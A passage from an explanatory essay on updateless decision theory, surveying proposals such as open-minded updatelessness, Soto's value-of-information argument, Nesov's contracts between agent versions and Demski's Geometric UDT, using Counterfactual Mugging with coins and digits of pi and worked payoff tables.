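| Pay only if the first bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pay only if the first bit is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |

If Omega doesn't change the first bit, the agent can look at it and then choose a policy. It will pay if it sees 1 and refuse if it sees 0, which is the best policy in that column. If Omega always imagines a 0, an agent that looks first will refuse whatever it sees and get nothing. The agent should instead choose the last policy in the table before looking at the bit.

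The general rule is to learn everything that stays the same in the predictor's counterfactual, and then fix a policy about the rest. For the two digits of pi, if Omega imagines a different 10,000th digit but the same 20th, the agent should use the 20th when it chooses its policy and ignore the 10,000th. I think this is the best principle anyone has proposed for deciding how much to work out first. But an agent can use it only if it knows what Omega leaves unchanged, and nobody has a general rule for changing one digit of pi without changing anything else. According to the post, its proof also assumes ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't quite apply to logical inductors.

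### Changing the prior later

Another approach is to let an agent fix its policy early and correct some of its mistakes later. Macé and colleagues propose this for possibilities the agent never considered. Their example is a game of Chicken against a predictor who moves first. If Alice's policy is never to swerve, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves, and she loses nothing. A "crazy" predictor never swerves, so the same policy leads to a crash and she loses 10. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor doesn't, she loses 1 against either predictor. If the probability of a crazy predictor is *p*, her expected payoff is −10*p* from never swerving and −1 from the other policy, so she should swerve when *p* is above 1/10.

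Suppose Alice decides never to swerve without having considered that crazy predictors might exist. She thinks of this possibility only when she sees the predictor driving straight at her. If she is *closed-minded*, she keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is *open-minded*, she revises her prior by asking what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start. If the answer is one half, she swerves. A normal predictor can exploit this by driving straight at her just to make her think of crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can both always be best by the revised prior and be safe from this trick, and they prefer policies that are always best by the revised prior.

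"Open-Minded Updatelessness" leaves logical uncertainty for later work. Under its definition, an open-minded agent would probably still pay when the coin is replaced by a digit of pi. The agent knew from the start that the digit might be even, so calculating it reveals no possibility that the agent had overlooked.

Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) goes further by considering whether to let an agent absorb ordinary evidence too, after a delay. A wiki entry on open-minded updatelessness, which he edited in May 2026, uses the term broadly for theories that allow some changes in probability without fully updating. In Demski's main example, Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, explaining that it is still using the original coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. An updateless agent pays forever, because if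 one exchange is worthwhile, they all are. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and thinks those who don't might if Omega used a digit of pi instead. One reader said he would keep paying when Omega used the coin but leaned towards never paying when it used the digit, because a different digit would be inconsistent with everything else.

Under a condition Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent acts on the beliefs it had at some earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward. For example, an agent might always use year-old beliefs. If Omega asks about the same digit every week, this agent pays $5,200 in the first year and then stops. Before anyone knew the digit, that policy was worth 0.5 × $520,000 − 0.5 × $5,200 = $257,400. If Omega used a new digit each week, the agent would keep paying as long as it hadn't worked out the digits a year in advance. The condition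 limits how much an agent can lose over a single fact but still lets it pay in other cases.

Demski used this condition to show that an updateless agent might never learn what problem it faces, but he didn't claim that every rational agent must satisfy it. An agent that expects to stop paying, however, has a reason to rewrite itself so that it never stops. Demski answered that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. He and colleagues have since sketched such results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

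One commenter doubted that results like these would hold widely. Someone who programs an AI to act in a certain way is probably most similar to other people, while the AI that acts a thousand years later may be most similar to other powerful AIs, so the two decisions are evidence about different agents. The programmer might therefore not want the AI to decide for itself, even if it used the same decision theory. Demski replied that any such theorem has to assume that the world responds only to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrives at it.

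He also argued that people can't simply trust their prior, because they don't know which prior they endorse. Suppose an AI's makers have narrowed the human prior to two candidates, and acting on an equal mixture of them would be disastrous as judged by the correct one. They would want the AI to find out which is correct and update on it, even if they wanted it to be updateless about coins. This is a good reason to let some beliefs change, but it doesn't show whether beliefs about the parity of a digit should be among them.

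### The value of information

Soto argues that no method can combine all the benefits of learning and of staying updateless. Knowing a digit helps whenever the right act depends on it, but in the mugging, an agent gains by acting the same way whatever the digit is. The agent therefore needs a rule for when to use the digit. If it bases this rule on the digit, it has already lost the benefit of being updateless, but if it chooses the rule without knowing the digit, it may choose badly.

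None of this requires an agent to avoid learning. Nesov pointed out in reply to Soto that an agent can learn a fact first and choose its policy about that fact without using it, as long as it keeps the two steps separate. He also thought that a simple first step makes it easier for others to understand the agent and coordinate with it.

Demski hoped for a compromise in which the agent pays Omega only a limited number of times. He suggested that this would let one "have some cake and eat some too". A critic replied that with five cakes you can eat some and keep others, but you can't do both with the same cake. Similarly, the agent can't both accept and refuse the same offer, but I don't think this counts against the compromise, which is about how many offers to accept.

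Soto's argument is also compatible with agents doing well in practice. An early stage could understand Omega's offer long before it works out the 10,000th digit of pi, so it may have plenty of time to choose a policy of paying. It would have no such interval for a claim as simple as "the second prime is 4". Soto recommends studying which facts are safe to learn in the world we live in, because no rule works for every prior. He expects real agents to resemble a version of policy selection in which the part that chooses policies also learns, but slowly. Such an agent would pay Omega for a long time and might eventually stop.

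One of Soto's readers proposed a simpler rule, that agents should update on what they calculate but not on what they observe. Such an agent would pay when Omega uses a coin and refuse when it uses a digit. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and the reader was willing to lose money in the digit cases because he didn't expect many such offers. Soto answered that there is no sharp boundary between calculating and observing, a problem that had already come up with Nesov's calculator. He also doubted that other agents would give up the advantage of being updateless about mathematics.

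### Contracts between versions of an agent

Nesov suggested replacing the single policy with many limited contracts between versions of an agent. In his example, one version knows that the 100th digit of pi is odd, another is supposed to know that it is even, and a third doesn't know. The first might ignore the second because no sane agent could be in its position. But the third has to take both seriously, and the first cares about the third, so the first can consider the second from the third's point of view. A similar proposal in the discussion under *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* treats the contracts themselves as agents, which should keep coordinating with one another as they grow more capable.

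This way, an agent doesn't have to choose a single moment of ignorance for all her decisions. She could have a contract about the 10,000th digit and none about the second prime. But when Omega asks for $100, the version of her who knows that the digit is even still needs a reason to honour the contract. The version who doesn't know would want her to pay, but can offer her nothing in return.

Demski's defence contains a rough calculation of how such a bargain might work. Omega will ask up to five times about the same coin, and the agent starts with $500. It chooses how often to agree by maximising the *product* of what it would have on each side, as in the Nash bargaining solution:

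| Times it agrees | Money on the reward side | Money on the asking side | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

It therefore agrees twice, while an agent that maximised its average would agree all five times. The calculation assumes that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree.

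*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, changes that assumption. The bargainers are the agent's hypotheses about the world, and if they don't agree, the agent acts updatefully, so each hypothesis can expect at least as much as an updateful agent would have given it. In Demski's example, an AI's makers are unsure whether people value rainbows or puppies. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and one full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI can soon find out which is true. If each hypothesis cares only about the world where it is true, finding out and acting accordingly is worth 95 on average. But if each cares equally about both worlds, always making rainbows is worth 100. An updateless AI would then make rainbows even after learning that people want puppies, whereas under the bargain the puppy hypothesis can block this.

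One commenter thought that making rainbows would be right in that case, since they are easier to make and it no longer matters which world one is in. Demski replied that this would be an avoidable disaster for people who truly valued puppies. He conceded that the method has a different flaw when two hypotheses about values are exactly opposed. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the product is always zero and the method can't detect improvements under any other hypothesis.

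Demski doesn't apply the 2025 proposal to Counterfactual Mugging, but the result can be worked out. If "odd" and "even" are separate hypotheses, the fallback is to refuse, which gives each nothing. Paying would leave "even" $100 worse off, so the bargain rejects it. In the calculation with $500, it would reject the first payment too. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, paying on both sides gives each hypothesis $9,900, so the bargain accepts it. When each outcome has its own hypothesis, the bargain therefore accepts all-upside cases and rejects a mugging that stands alone, though it could accept one as part of a larger deal, for example if a second Omega asked for money on odd digits.

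However, the agent could treat "the digit is equally likely to be odd or even" as a single hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the expected gain from paying is $4,950, so it would favor paying. Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability so that the result depends less on how the agent divides them, but "even" could still block the payment if it counted as a separate hypothesis. The agent would therefore need a rule for whether to count two possible values of a digit as one hypothesis or two.
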